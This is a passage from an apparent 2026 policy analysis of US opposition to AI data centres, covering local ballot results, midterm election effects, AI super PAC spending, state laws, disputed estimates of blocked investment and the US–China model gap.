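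| Refused to open land to data centres | 5: four in Wilmington, one in Boulder City, Nevada | The existing land-use rules stay in place. |
| Rejected terms for talks with a developer | 1 in Ashville, Ohio | The village loses its agreed basis for negotiating. |
| Gave officials non-binding advice | 9: seven in Illinois, one each in New Jersey and Ohio | None. |

Nine of the 40 results therefore changed no law, although a council would be brave to ignore them.

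Ohio had 21 of the 41 ballot measures. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts (Trapnell, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, 2026). Twenty-five megawatts is roughly the average demand of 20,000 American homes. Meta's planned site in Piqua could use up to 1,400 megawatts, and voters there approved an outright ban. They also removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported Meta (Stanciuc, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, 2026).

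Edgewater, Florida, and several Ohio towns wrote their limits into their city charters, which work like local constitutions. A council generally can't change a charter without another public vote, so these limits are harder to undo than an ordinary moratorium. But a developer can still build just outside town limits, sue, or ask the state legislature to overrule the town.

Many of the margins were large. *The GOP Wasn't the Only Midterms Loser* (Arria, 2026) reports that 77% of Edgewater's voters approved its ban. A grassroots group called Conserve Ohio supported charter amendments in ten cities and villages, and all ten passed. One of the group's founders told Ruddock that several got more than 70% of the vote (*Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, 2026).

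The electorates were often small. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, the April vote on whether large tax-incentive districts should need public approval was 2,710 to 1,371, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. Wilmington's signature requirement implies that only about 3,200 people voted there in the previous election for governor. Nobody seems to have published turnout for all 41 November measures. But those measures shared a ballot with races for Congress, so they reached many people who would never attend a planning meeting, and a 70% vote must have included far more people than a handful of activists.

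The one exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects, including data centres. That vote is hard to interpret because a resident could dislike data centres without wanting to slow down a new factory.

A score of 40 to 1 makes Americans sound more united than they are. If about 70% of people oppose a local data centre, as Gallup found in March, nearly every town will vote for limits, even though about 30% of residents disagree. The towns that voted were also not a random sample. Many voted because a developer had already proposed a project, or because residents were worried enough to collect signatures.

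Other attempts never reached the voters. In Marana, Arizona, the town clerk rejected about 2,800 signatures because the petitions lacked legal descriptions of the land. A Missouri judge ruled that residents of Independence couldn't hold a referendum on a data centre's tax breaks. In Mason, Michigan, opponents petitioned for a vote on a data-centre ordinance they considered too weak, so the council repealed it. The mayor pointed out that the council could pass it again at its next meeting.

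### Texas and the national swing

The most surprising Democratic victories were in Texas, where the party had not won a statewide election since 1994. Gina Hinojosa defeated Governor Greg Abbott after blaming him for the speed of data-centre construction. She promised a moratorium until the state passed laws to protect water, electricity, air and property rights. James Talarico won a US Senate seat after calling for the state to end its sales-tax exemption for data centres, which researchers at Good Jobs First expect to cost Texas about $3.3 billion.

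Talarico can't carry out that promise as a senator, because Congress doesn't set Texas's sales tax. Hinojosa will have more power over data centres, but her opponent, Abbott, had also acted against them, telling the state's environmental regulator on 21 September to halt data-centre permits. Texans who wanted a pause could therefore have voted for either candidate, though they might have trusted Hinojosa more to continue it.

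*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats win. But Democrats won almost everywhere. *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world* (Friedman, 2026) counts at least seven Senate seats and five governorships that changed hands, and cites a projection of at least 258 Democratic House seats. Two days after the vote, Democrats had gained members in 54 state legislative chambers and Republicans in none.

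One of those Senate seats was in South Carolina, which Donald Trump won by about 18 points in 2024, compared with about 14 in Texas. A swing big enough to flip South Carolina would probably have flipped Texas even if data centres had not been an issue, so the national swing explains most of the result. Data centres could still have added to the swing in both states.

An NBC exit poll found that 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. That is far above the 1% for AI in Navigator's May poll, largely because voters in the exit poll could call several issues "major". Many of the 56% would have voted for the same party anyway. Still, the result makes it harder to argue that AI was irrelevant to the election.

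Campaigns evidently thought the issue would help them. Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) found advertisements about AI or holding technology companies accountable in 136 Democratic races, compared with two advertisements that mentioned Big Tech between 2020 and 2024. The group campaigns against large technology companies, so it has an interest in showing that the message works. It estimates that the advertisements cost about $60 million, or some $440,000 per race, a small part of the almost $11 billion in political advertising that the tracking firm AdImpact had forecast for these elections.

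The link between data centres and the office being elected is clearer in Georgia, where the Public Service Commission regulates electricity prices. Its commissioners can decide how much of a new power plant a data centre has to pay for, whereas a senator can only push for a law. Democrats won two of the five seats in 2025, when electricity bills and data centres dominated the campaign, and a third in November 2026, which gave them control. Even so, the national mood must have helped the third candidate.

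Comparing similar Texas counties with and without planned data centres would give a better estimate of the issue's effect. If Hinojosa improved on earlier Democratic results by the same amount in both groups, data centres probably won her few votes, unless people far from the sites were just as angry.

### Two networks of AI money

Donors with a stake in AI funded both sides of the argument over regulation. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that began in August 2025, supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its largest donors. By April 2026 it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

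The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. In February, Anthropic announced that it would give $20 million to an affiliated nonprofit that opposes federal attempts to freeze state laws without adequate national rules (WYSU, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred its money from being spent on elections, though its chief executive personally gave Public First $1 million. This restriction has limited effect, because a gift that covers a group's other costs frees up money for campaigning.

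Neither network represents the anti-AI movement, since both depend on people who profit from AI. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC backed by technology workers, comes closer. It had nearly $400,000 in July, compared with Leading the Future's $31 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

The totals vary because some count donations and others count spending. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) says AI companies and a few individuals had given more than $180 million to super PACs and related groups by late September. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats. The rest could have gone to state elections, other advertising or staff, or remained unspent.

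Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, more than on any other candidate in a competitive November race. Graham lost to her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans whom either AI network supported in the closest races also lost.

The losses don't prove that AI money put voters off, because spending on Republicans went badly that year whatever its purpose. Abbott also lost, even though he had a $106 million war chest, according to *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics* (Gioino, 2026).

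A network's overall win rate is even less informative, because a super PAC can raise it by giving small sums to candidates who were going to win anyway. By the summer, 25 of the 28 candidates that Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, according to an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's official website. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how such giving raised the win rate of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that AI donors copied. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

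### The Manhattan primary

The biggest fight between the two AI networks was the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. The district is so Democratic that the primary winner almost always takes the seat. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman, co-wrote the RAISE Act, New York's safety law for the most advanced AI systems.

Leading the Future chose Bores as its first target in November 2025, when he was far from the favourite. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, thought the attack had helped him because it made a little-known candidate the enemy of a $100 million fund. The network later spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Fortune (2026) put support from all the pro-safety groups at $19 million, which would bring total spending for and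 against him to about $27 million.

Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who got 39% of the vote without major help from any AI company. Lasher told both companies behind the networks that he "won't be taking my cues from either of you".

Leading the Future succeeded in defeating Bores, but Lasher, who won, was not an opponent of regulation and had also campaigned on AI safety. Public First outspent its rival by nearly two to one and lost. Brad Carson, who helps to run Public First, called the result "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory" in an article on Encode AI's website. He argued that pressure from his network had pushed OpenAI to distance itself from Leading the Future. Carson had an interest in playing down the loss, and OpenAI could have had its own reasons, such as the unpopularity of data centres.

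*What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the industry's aim as blocking state AI rules and punishing lawmakers who push for them. Legislators in other states might learn from Bores that writing an AI law can attract $8 million in attacks, but also twice as much in support.

After the primary, the industry became more cautious. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. That month Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

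The Manhattan result also doesn't show how voters feel about AI, partly because super PACs often run ads about other issues. In the Illinois primaries in March, AI and cryptocurrency groups mentioned their industries only occasionally and talked more about opposing Trump, according to Fortune (2026).

### Where Sanders and Bannon disagree

Bernie Sanders, a socialist senator, and Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, both want to stop companies from building superintelligence. A year before the midterms, Republican senator Josh Hawley was worried about data centres and electricity prices (Fortune, 2025). Their alliance has no joint programme or leader. It is mostly people who oppose the same things and sometimes sign the same statement or vote the same way.

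The opposition is most effective when it tries to block something. In 2025 House Republicans tried to impose a ten-year ban on states enforcing AI laws. Steve Bannon, several Republican governors, unions and child-safety groups campaigned against the ban, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it.

Sanders and Bannon find it harder to agree on what to do instead. Sanders wants a tax on companies that replace workers with machines and a 32-hour week with no loss of pay, which few Republicans would support. He has also invited Chinese academics to discuss AI safety with him, while Bannon wants to cut China off from American chips. A treaty to halt superintelligence would need China's agreement, so their disagreement over China affects the one demand they share.

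They could also disagree about energy. Some environmentalists oppose data centres for burning gas, while some rural conservatives also want to keep solar farms off farmland. A developer who promised to run a data centre on solar power might satisfy the environmentalists but anger the conservatives.

The alliance is easier to hold together in towns, because neighbours only have to agree about one site. Urbana, Ohio, passed its ban with more than 70% of the vote in a county where Trump won more than 70% in 2024, so many of his supporters must have voted for it.

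The midterms may make it harder for the parties to cooperate in Washington. Democrats used data centres to attack Republicans in many races, which gives Republicans who share their concerns less reason to help them. But Abbott's defeat could also lead some Republican politicians to move towards supporting limits.

### What has become law

States have passed most of the American laws that opponents of AI can point to:

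- **Safety.** California's 2025 law requires developers of the most advanced AI to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York followed with the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 after weakening it.
- **Voices.** In 2024 Tennessee gave people a right to stop others from using AI to imitate their voices commercially, which helps singers and voice actors in a way copyright does not.
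- **Electricity.** Oregon passed a law in 2025 that makes regulators put data centres in a separate class of customers, so that households don't pay for equipment built for them. Texas passed one the same year that lets the grid operator cut power to large new users in an emergency.

None of these laws bans AI or stops a company from building a more powerful model, so they would not satisfy PauseAI. The Oregon law is closer to what residents want, because it could reduce their bills.

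Maine came closest to a statewide halt. In April 2026 its legislature passed a temporary ban on large data centres, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, saying it should have exempted a project in a town that had lost its paper mill. Her elected successor, Hannah Pingree, has called for a pause. The governors-elect of Georgia, Ohio and Texas have also called for one, according to *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026).

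In March 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium on new AI data centres that would last until Congress passed protections for workers, consumers and the environment. Neither this proposal nor the bill to pause superintelligence that Sanders proposed in September has become law.

The new Congress is unlikely to pass either bill over Trump's opposition. Overriding a veto requires a two-thirds vote in both chambers, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Even with 258 House seats, Democrats would need the votes of 32 Republicans there and more than ten in the Senate. They would also need every Democrat's vote, and some Democrats represent places that want data centres.

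Congress has passed one significant law against a harm from AI. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a request. Both parties supported it, as did Trump, who signed it. Large technology companies also supported it, which suggests that Congress finds it much easier to punish a specific abuse than to limit the industry.

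### The fight over pre-emption

Pre-emption means that a higher level of government overrides the rules of a lower one. Under the US constitution, a valid federal law takes precedence over a conflicting state law, so Congress could cancel California's safety rules without California's agreement. AI companies complain that fifty sets of rules would be expensive to follow. Their critics reply that the companies want to replace state rules with weak federal ones, or with none.

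After the Senate's 99–1 vote, supporters of pre-emption tried and failed to attach it to a defence bill. In an executive order on 11 December 2025, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so states can keep enforcing their laws unless a judge strikes them down.

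In *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, Chenoweth (2026) connects the contest over regulation with the money both networks put into state races. Leading the Future was still seeking a national law in November. The White House has also become more interested in regulating the most powerful models, so a compromise might combine federal safety rules with limits on what states can add. ControlAI's American allies could accept that if the federal rules were strict enough, but Leading the Future would want light rules.

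Pre-emption of AI laws wouldn't automatically undo a town's ban on data centres, because a ban like Edgewater's regulates land use rather than how AI models work. In his order, Trump also told the officials drafting the national law not to pre-empt most state rules on data-centre infrastructure. State legislatures are a greater threat to local bans, because towns get most of their powers from the state. A legislature that wanted data centres could forbid towns to ban them, as some states have limited local restrictions on gas drilling.

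### Ireland

Data centres became a party issue in Ireland before ChatGPT was released. In 2021 the Social Democrats, then a small opposition party, asked parliament to support a moratorium, and the socialist party People Before Profit proposed a ban. Data centres used about 22% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024, a far larger share than in the United States, so opponents could argue that they threatened the national supply.

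Ireland's main governing parties, Fianna Fáil and Fine Gael, refused to ban data centres and stayed in power after the 2024 election. But the grid operator effectively stopped accepting new ones around Dublin because it feared power shortages. In December 2025 the energy regulator opened the way for more, but required large new sites to provide enough generation or storage to match their demand.

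The Irish restrictions came from engineers and regulators who were worried about the grid, while the parties that wanted a ban failed to persuade parliament. The same could happen in parts of the United States where electricity is scarce. A restriction on data centres therefore isn't always a victory for the people who campaigned for one.

### Organised power or local discontent

Ohio is a good test of how organised the American opposition is. In an October poll, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres, and towns across the state voted for limits. But campaigners who wanted a permanent statewide ban on data centres above 25 megawatts needed 413,487 valid signatures by 1 July, and the measure did not appear on the November ballot. Determined neighbours can collect 1,500 signatures in Wilmington, but collecting more than 400,000 in a few months usually takes millions of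 dollars and paid staff, which the opponents of data centres seem to lack.

Most of the 40 results look like local discontent expressed through a vote. Conserve Ohio is an exception. It helped ten communities and won in all of them, which suggests that local groups are starting to share legal texts and experience. The general election results owe more to Trump's unpopularity than to any campaign about AI.

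Discontent can be powerful without much organisation. Abbott had welcomed the industry for years but halted permits six weeks before the election, presumably because he feared losing votes. The officials in Piqua lost their jobs, and other politicians can see the risk to their own without being lobbied.

However, this power applies only to buildings that people can see and vote on. None of the 41 measures dealt with superintelligence or with artists' right to refuse the use of their work in AI training. The campaigners who care most about those issues have to persuade legislators one at a time, as ControlAI does in Britain, or wait for the courts to rule.

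Passing state laws will take more organisation than winning the November elections did. In Texas, Democrats won the state House, but Republicans still control the Senate. Hinojosa may be able to continue Abbott's halt on permits when she takes office in January, but the laws she promised will need Republican votes to pass before the legislative session ends in mid-2027.

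## Has the opposition stopped projects or reduced investment?

A developer that loses a vote in one Ohio town can apply in the next, so the November results don't show whether opponents have reduced investment in AI or only moved it. Estimates of the effect usually give a dollar total, and the totals conflict. An Economist editorial in June 2026 said protests had stopped projects worth nearly $100 billion. *Q1 2026*, a summary by Data Center Watch, which tracks opposition to data centres, said opponents had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion between January and March alone.

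The two figures very probably come from the same source. Data Center Watch estimated that $98 billion of projects were blocked or delayed between late March and June 2025. If The Economist rounded that figure, it used a year-old estimate for a single quarter. The estimate also included projects that developers were still trying to build, so protests had not stopped all the projects it counted.

### Totals since 2023

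Data Center Watch has published these totals for the United States:

| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to March 2025 | 16 | $64 billion |
| Late March to June 2025 | 20 | $98 billion |
| All of 2025 | At least 48 | $152 billion or $156 billion |
| January to March 2026 | At least 75 | $130 billion |
| April to June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion |

Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* gives both values for 2025. Fortune (2026) gives the number of projects for that year, and Egan, writing for the research firm Industrial Info Resources, gives the number for the second quarter.

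A few very large projects can account for most of the total value. The 20 projects affected in the second quarter of 2025 were worth an average of $4.9 billion each, compared with $1.7 billion for the 75 affected in early 2026. The number of affected projects almost quadrupled, but their total value rose by only a third.

TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reported in September that the number of projects affected by opposition fell by 40% between the first and second quarters of 2026, and their value by nearly half. One quarter's decline does not show that the opposition has peaked. The 45 projects affected in the second quarter were still more than half of the large projects that Data Center Watch began tracking in that quarter, though the group looks for opposition and so probably finds contested projects more easily than uncontested ones.

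Other researchers get smaller totals. STL Partners, a consultancy, put disrupted investment at roughly $77 billion in the United States and $42 billion in Europe, according to The News International's *Data centre backlash hits $42bn of Europe projects* (2026). Gutierrez (2026), in *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers*, a report for the climate consultancy Carbon Direct, counted 46 American projects worth $137 billion to $172 billion between January 2024 and May 2026. Data Center Watch's figures for 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 alone add up to more than $280 billion. Gutierrez used narrower criteria, including only large or explicitly AI-related projects and leaving out those that failed for reasons other than opposition, such as trouble getting a grid connection.

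### Who runs Data Center Watch

Data Center Watch belongs to 10a Labs and is not a campaign group, despite its name. Gizmodo describes 10a Labs as a firm that does AI research and red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. On its website, Data Center Watch has called itself a consulting firm that helps clients "identify and evaluate political risks to large data center projects".

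It also sells its findings. The full version of Data Center Watch's *Q2 2025 Update* cost $2,500. The firm therefore benefits when the opposition looks large, though its customers would presumably stop paying if its warnings were often wrong. The first report is the easiest to check because it describes all 16 projects for free, while the firm charges for project-level data for later quarters.

### What counts, and at whose price

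Data Center Watch's first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, counts a project as blocked if the authorities refused it for good or the developer withdrew it because of local opposition. A delayed project has missed its original timetable, but the developer is still seeking approval. By these definitions, opponents had blocked $18 billion of projects and delayed $46 billion.

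Some of the delays were short or uncertain. Santa Clara, California, refused a data centre in March 2024 and approved it five months later, but Data Center Watch kept it on its list. Powhatan County, Virginia, approved a $3 billion project in October 2024. Data Center Watch still counted it as delayed the following March, because the project needed new power lines that residents might also oppose.

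A withdrawal may not be final either. Gutierrez says Google withdrew a project in Franklin Township, Indiana, minutes before the decisive council vote. This let the company reapply after three months instead of the year it would have had to wait after a refusal. Developers withdrew 20 of the 46 projects in his study before a formal vote. Others are suing to revive projects, and TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* says some have already won.

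The values come mostly from the developers' own announcements, which can include buildings they plan to add over many years. A developer who wants a council's approval has a reason to announce a large investment. Estimates for one project, the Saline Township data centre, have ranged from $4.8 billion to $43 billion, so its effect on a total would depend heavily on the date of the estimate.

Other values are too low. Data Center Watch lists the Santa Clara project at $79 million, which is only what the developer paid for the property. Three of the 16 projects, including two of Amazon's, had no published value and added nothing to the total. Gutierrez sometimes estimated a missing value from a project's size, which is one reason his total is a range. But in his summary he uses the top of that range and describes the whole sum as cancelled, although 14 of the projects had only stalled.

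TechRadar's headline that opposition "has cost $130 billion" is wrong even if every project value is correct, because most of that money was never spent. A developer that cancels a $10 billion project before construction loses what it paid for land, lawyers and design, but can invest the rest elsewhere.

### When a project moves

Data Center Watch treats a similar proposal at a nearby site as a separate project. Suppose a developer plans a $10 billion data centre:

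| What happens | Entry in the total |
|---|---|
| In January, County A postpones its vote. | $10 billion delayed |
| In June, the developer withdraws. | The same $10 billion, now blocked |
| In September, it proposes the same building in County B, where residents sue. | Another $10 billion, delayed |
| Two years later, the data centre opens in County B. | No change |

A report on the whole year would show $20 billion of disrupted investment, and adding up quarterly reports could give $30 billion. The developer has spent $10 billion, as planned, but later and in a different county.

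If the developer had borrowed $500 million at 8% to buy land and equipment, a year's delay would still cost it $40 million in interest, as well as a year's income from the data centre. That might ruin a small developer, but it is far less than $20 billion.

The largest blocked project in the first report may turn out much like this. Tract, which prepares sites for data centres, planned to spend $14 billion on 30 buildings west of Phoenix, Arizona. The Real Deal (2024) reported that it withdrew after the neighbouring cities of Goodyear and Buckeye objected. Within months, Tract proposed another project, this time in Buckeye itself and with the mayor's support, which CommercialSearch's *Tract Eyes Massive Data Center Campus Near Phoenix* called even larger. The Real Deal put the new campus at $20 billion and said construction could take 15 years.

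Data Center Watch mentions the second campus in its report but still counts the first as $14 billion of the $18 billion it lists as blocked. If Tract completes the second campus, the Phoenix area will have gained investment, but in May *Buckeye’s Next Growth Wave May not be Rooftops, but Megawatts* (Schutte, 2026) still described that campus as planned.

It is also debatable whether residents stopped the first campus. Data Center Watch says they pressed the authorities to refuse it. Gutierrez attributes the withdrawal mainly to formal letters from the two cities' professional planners. He found almost no public testimony, because the project never reached a hearing, but notes that a residents' coalition was growing at the time.

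Some delays may prove permanent. The largest delayed project is the PW Digital Gateway, a $24.7 billion plan beside a Civil War battlefield at Manassas, Virginia. The first report lists it as delayed by lawsuits. In July 2026 QTS, one of its two developers, abandoned the plan after further protests and legal challenges, according to S&P Global. If none of it is built, more than half of the value that Data Center Watch listed as delayed in 2025 will have been lost.

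### Investment and construction in 2026

Companies are still spending much more than before. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected in the summer to invest about $710 billion in 2026, nearly twice as much as in 2025 and nearly four times as much as in 2023, according to Industrial Info Resources. The firm also counted $49.3 billion of capital investment in American data centres in the second quarter, up 22% on a year earlier. At that rate, a year's investment would be less than $200 billion, so most of the $710 billion must be for other things, presumably including chips and projects abroad.

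Opponents blocked or delayed data centre projects worth $198 billion in the first half of 2026. Industrial Info Resources lists 2,441 American data centres, worth $2.48 trillion, that are due to start construction between January 2026 and December 2028. The disrupted projects equal 8% of that total, but the disruption covers only six months of the three years. If opponents kept up the same pace for all three years, they would affect nearly $1.2 trillion of projects, almost half of the planned total. Many of those projects would be delayed rather than blocked, and some might be counted more than once.

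Finished buildings are better evidence than announcements. Data Center Frontier's *CBRE* summarises a property company's figures for the main North American markets in the first half of 2026. Total data centre capacity in those markets had grown by 33.7% in a year, to 10,903 megawatts, and another 7,481 megawatts were under construction. Both figures were records. They show no overall slowdown in these markets, although Platformer wrote in the summer that public opposition was putting "an increasingly hard brake" on the industry's construction plans.

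The opposition may have slowed that growth in construction. Customers wanted more data centres than they could get, so something was limiting supply. Only 1.4% of the capacity in those markets was vacant, and companies had already leased about 80% of what was under construction.

### Power, chips and money

The effect of blocked projects on the total number of data centres built depends on whether companies are short of chips or sites. Suppose they have enough chips for 100 data centres and 120 suitable sites with power. If residents block ten sites, the companies can still build 100 data centres. But if there are only 90 sites, blocking ten reduces the number they can build from 90 to 80.

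Electricity was probably the main limit in late 2025, when Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company had chips it couldn't plug in because it lacked buildings with power. But if the shortage of memory chips is now the main limit, blocking one site may free chips for another site.

In February 2026 the energy research firm Sightline Climate estimated that 30% to 50% of the year's planned data centres would open late. It cited limited power, community opposition and shortages of grid equipment (Hiar, 2026, *Data center construction delays grow*). More than a quarter of the 110 projects due in 2025 had been late, but Sightline's database contained only nine cancellations (Axios, 2026, *Global AI data center boom hits delays*).

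Many announced projects would probably fail even if nobody objected. *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) reports that the energy analysts Currence counted about 190 gigawatts of capacity announced since 2024. About 16 gigawatts were due to open in 2026, but only about 5 were visibly under construction in July. A large data centre usually takes 12 to 18 months to build, so most of the other 11 gigawatts could not open on time. Currence expected delays to only 30% to 50% of the year's capacity, which looks optimistic given its own figures.

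Totals of disrupted investment can overstate the effect of opposition. A developer may announce a data centre campus before it has a tenant, a loan or a grid connection. If residents then defeat the project, its full price is included in the total, even though it might have collapsed anyway. The developer may also prefer to blame residents for a failure that had other causes.

The causes of delay also overlap. In Fairfax County, Virginia, officals gave initial approval to a data centre in September 2024, and residents turned to fighting the substation and power lines it needed. If the project opens late because it has no electricity, an analyst could correctly attribute the delay to either the grid or the opposition. Data Center Watch itself warns that blaming opposition alone "oversimplifies a complex landscape". No published count seems to divide the delays reliably by cause, so the share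 due to opposition is unknown.

A loss of funding could stop far more construction than residents have. Semafor's *AI spending boom could end in global bust, report says* (2026) describes a June warning from the Bank for International Settlements, which advises central banks, that disappointing returns could lead investors to cut off funding suddenly. Paul Krugman raised the same question in the title of an October article, *Will the AI Investment Splurge Last?* If spending collapsed, campaigners might take credit for cancellations caused by the loss of funding.

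### What investors hear

Companies have begun to treat local opposition as a business risk. In an October 2025 securities filing, Microsoft told investors that community opposition and local moratoriums could impede or delay its construction. This is weak evidence of damage, because companies disclose almost anything that might go wrong, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, but it does show that Microsoft's lawyers considered the risk worth including. *Protests Against Data Centers Are Now Threatening $130 Billion* (Wilkins, 2026) takes the rising "social risk" of data centres as a sign that opposition is already having a financial impact.

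Forecasters disagree about how much worse the disruption will get. Sightline told Axios that it expected new moratorium proposals to "meaningfully increase" the risk of delays and cancellations. In October, Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* described the delays and moratoriums as real but only part of the story. Both could be right, since cancellations and construction can rise together while developers are proposing so many projects.

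In *Is AI the new fracking?* in the Financial Times, Rana Foroohar compares data centres with fracking, a method of extracting oil and gas from rock that many communities fought. She thinks the backlash could significantly affect markets. Fracking's history is less encouraging for opponents than the comparison suggests. New York State banned it in 2014, but American gas production went on to break records because companies kept drilling in states such as Texas and Pennsylvania.

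Data centres might be easier to restrict than gas drilling, because 843 groups in 49 states oppose them. A developer can't avoid that opposition as easily as a gas company could leave New York. But a developer can build anywhere with land, power and a fast enough connection, whereas a gas company has to drill where the gas is.

If projects do move, they may go to places where people are less able to resist them. Gutierrez examined the population within three miles of each of his 46 sites. Only four had a high enough concentration of non-white residents for the US Environmental Protection Agency to flag them, and only two had a high enough concentration of low-income residents. Most were close to the national average. This gives some reason to fear that projects defeated in one town could end up burdening a poorer one, but the study doesn't follow the projects to their next location and has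 no comparison group of communities that fought and lost.

### How to tell a loss from a move

Researchers could follow every withdrawn project for five years and record whether the developer or its customer opened something similar elsewhere. They would need to measure capacity in megawatts connected to the grid, because announced prices are unreliable. If most of the lost megawatts reappeared within a few years, opponents would mainly have changed where companies built and how long it took.

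Researchers could also compare counties where the vote was close. A county whose board approves a data centre by 3 votes to 2 is probably much like one whose board rejects it by 3 to 2, so comparing many such counties would show how a refusal affects local investment. It would not show the effect on national investment, because if a rejected project moved to a county that approved it, the comparison would record a large loss in one county and a large gain in the other, even though the country had lost nothing. To account for such moves, researchers would have to add up construction across whole regions, including neighbouring states.

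New York may provide the most useful test of whether opposition reduces investment or moves it elsewhere. On 14 July 2026 it became the first state to halt construction of large data centres, for up to a year. If developers with plans in New York build the same capacity in Pennsylvania or Ohio, the halt will have moved investment. The evidence for a reduction would be stronger if total construction in the region fell below what developers had planned, other regions did not make up the difference, and companies still had the money and chips to build.

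## Would slowing AI in the West hand the lead to China?

China might gain if America built fewer data centres overall, though not if a project simply moved from New York to Ohio. The Economist warned in June that China would keep building while the West held back. In Contrepoints, Carbon said that France could fall behind for good if it restricted AI.

The argument about China depends on four claims:

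1. Opponents reduce the computing power of Western AI companies, or delay their models in some other way.
2. China does not slow down as well.
3. The slowdown is big enough for China to overtake.
4. China's lead lasts, or does serious harm while it exists.

### How far behind China is

Most estimates put the best Chinese models three to nine months behind the best American ones. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that every leading model since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the gap at up to nine months. At the low end, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that a Chinese model matched an earlier American one within 93 days.

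The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. It estimated each model's ability from how many questions it solved and how hard those were. By this measure, DeepSeek was eight months behind, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek solves half the time.

DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of only two months. But CAISI included tests that the public can't see, so developers could not have trained their models on the questions. One of these tests asks a model to rewrite software in another programming language. DeepSeek scored 44% on it and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI is part of a government that wants to win the race, but it committed to its tests in advance.

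In October, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its index so that 60% of it depends on private questions or answers. The measured gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones, which anyone can download and which are mostly Chinese, grew from 3 points to 12, although the Chinese models had not got worse. Less than three weeks earlier, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) had put China's lag at around 3%, the lowest on record.

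By early December, the top American model scored 65 on that index and the top Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to the Chinese entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (2026) in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*. Kimi had ranked fourth under the old version of the index and ranked 12th under the new one. The rank makes China look weaker than it is, since three American companies hold nearly all the top ten places.

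The gap is also wide in hacking, which matters for national security. On British and American government tests in July, the earlier Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

### China is short of chips

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the world's AI supercomputers and China about 15%. The sample covered only a fraction of such machines, so the shares are rough. American companies also spend more. Brookings reports that Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest more than $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend an average of nearly $180 billion each in 2026. Smaller Chinese companies are further behind. Epoch AI's *Keeping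 up with the GPTs* (2026) says Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. Chinese manufacturers can't make up the shortfall. In Egypt Independent, the consultant Paul Triolo says of China's AI developers, "Their problem is they can't get the volume." Donald Trump has approved exports of Nvidia's H200, an older but still powerful chip, though Beijing had not cleared its import when Triolo spoke.

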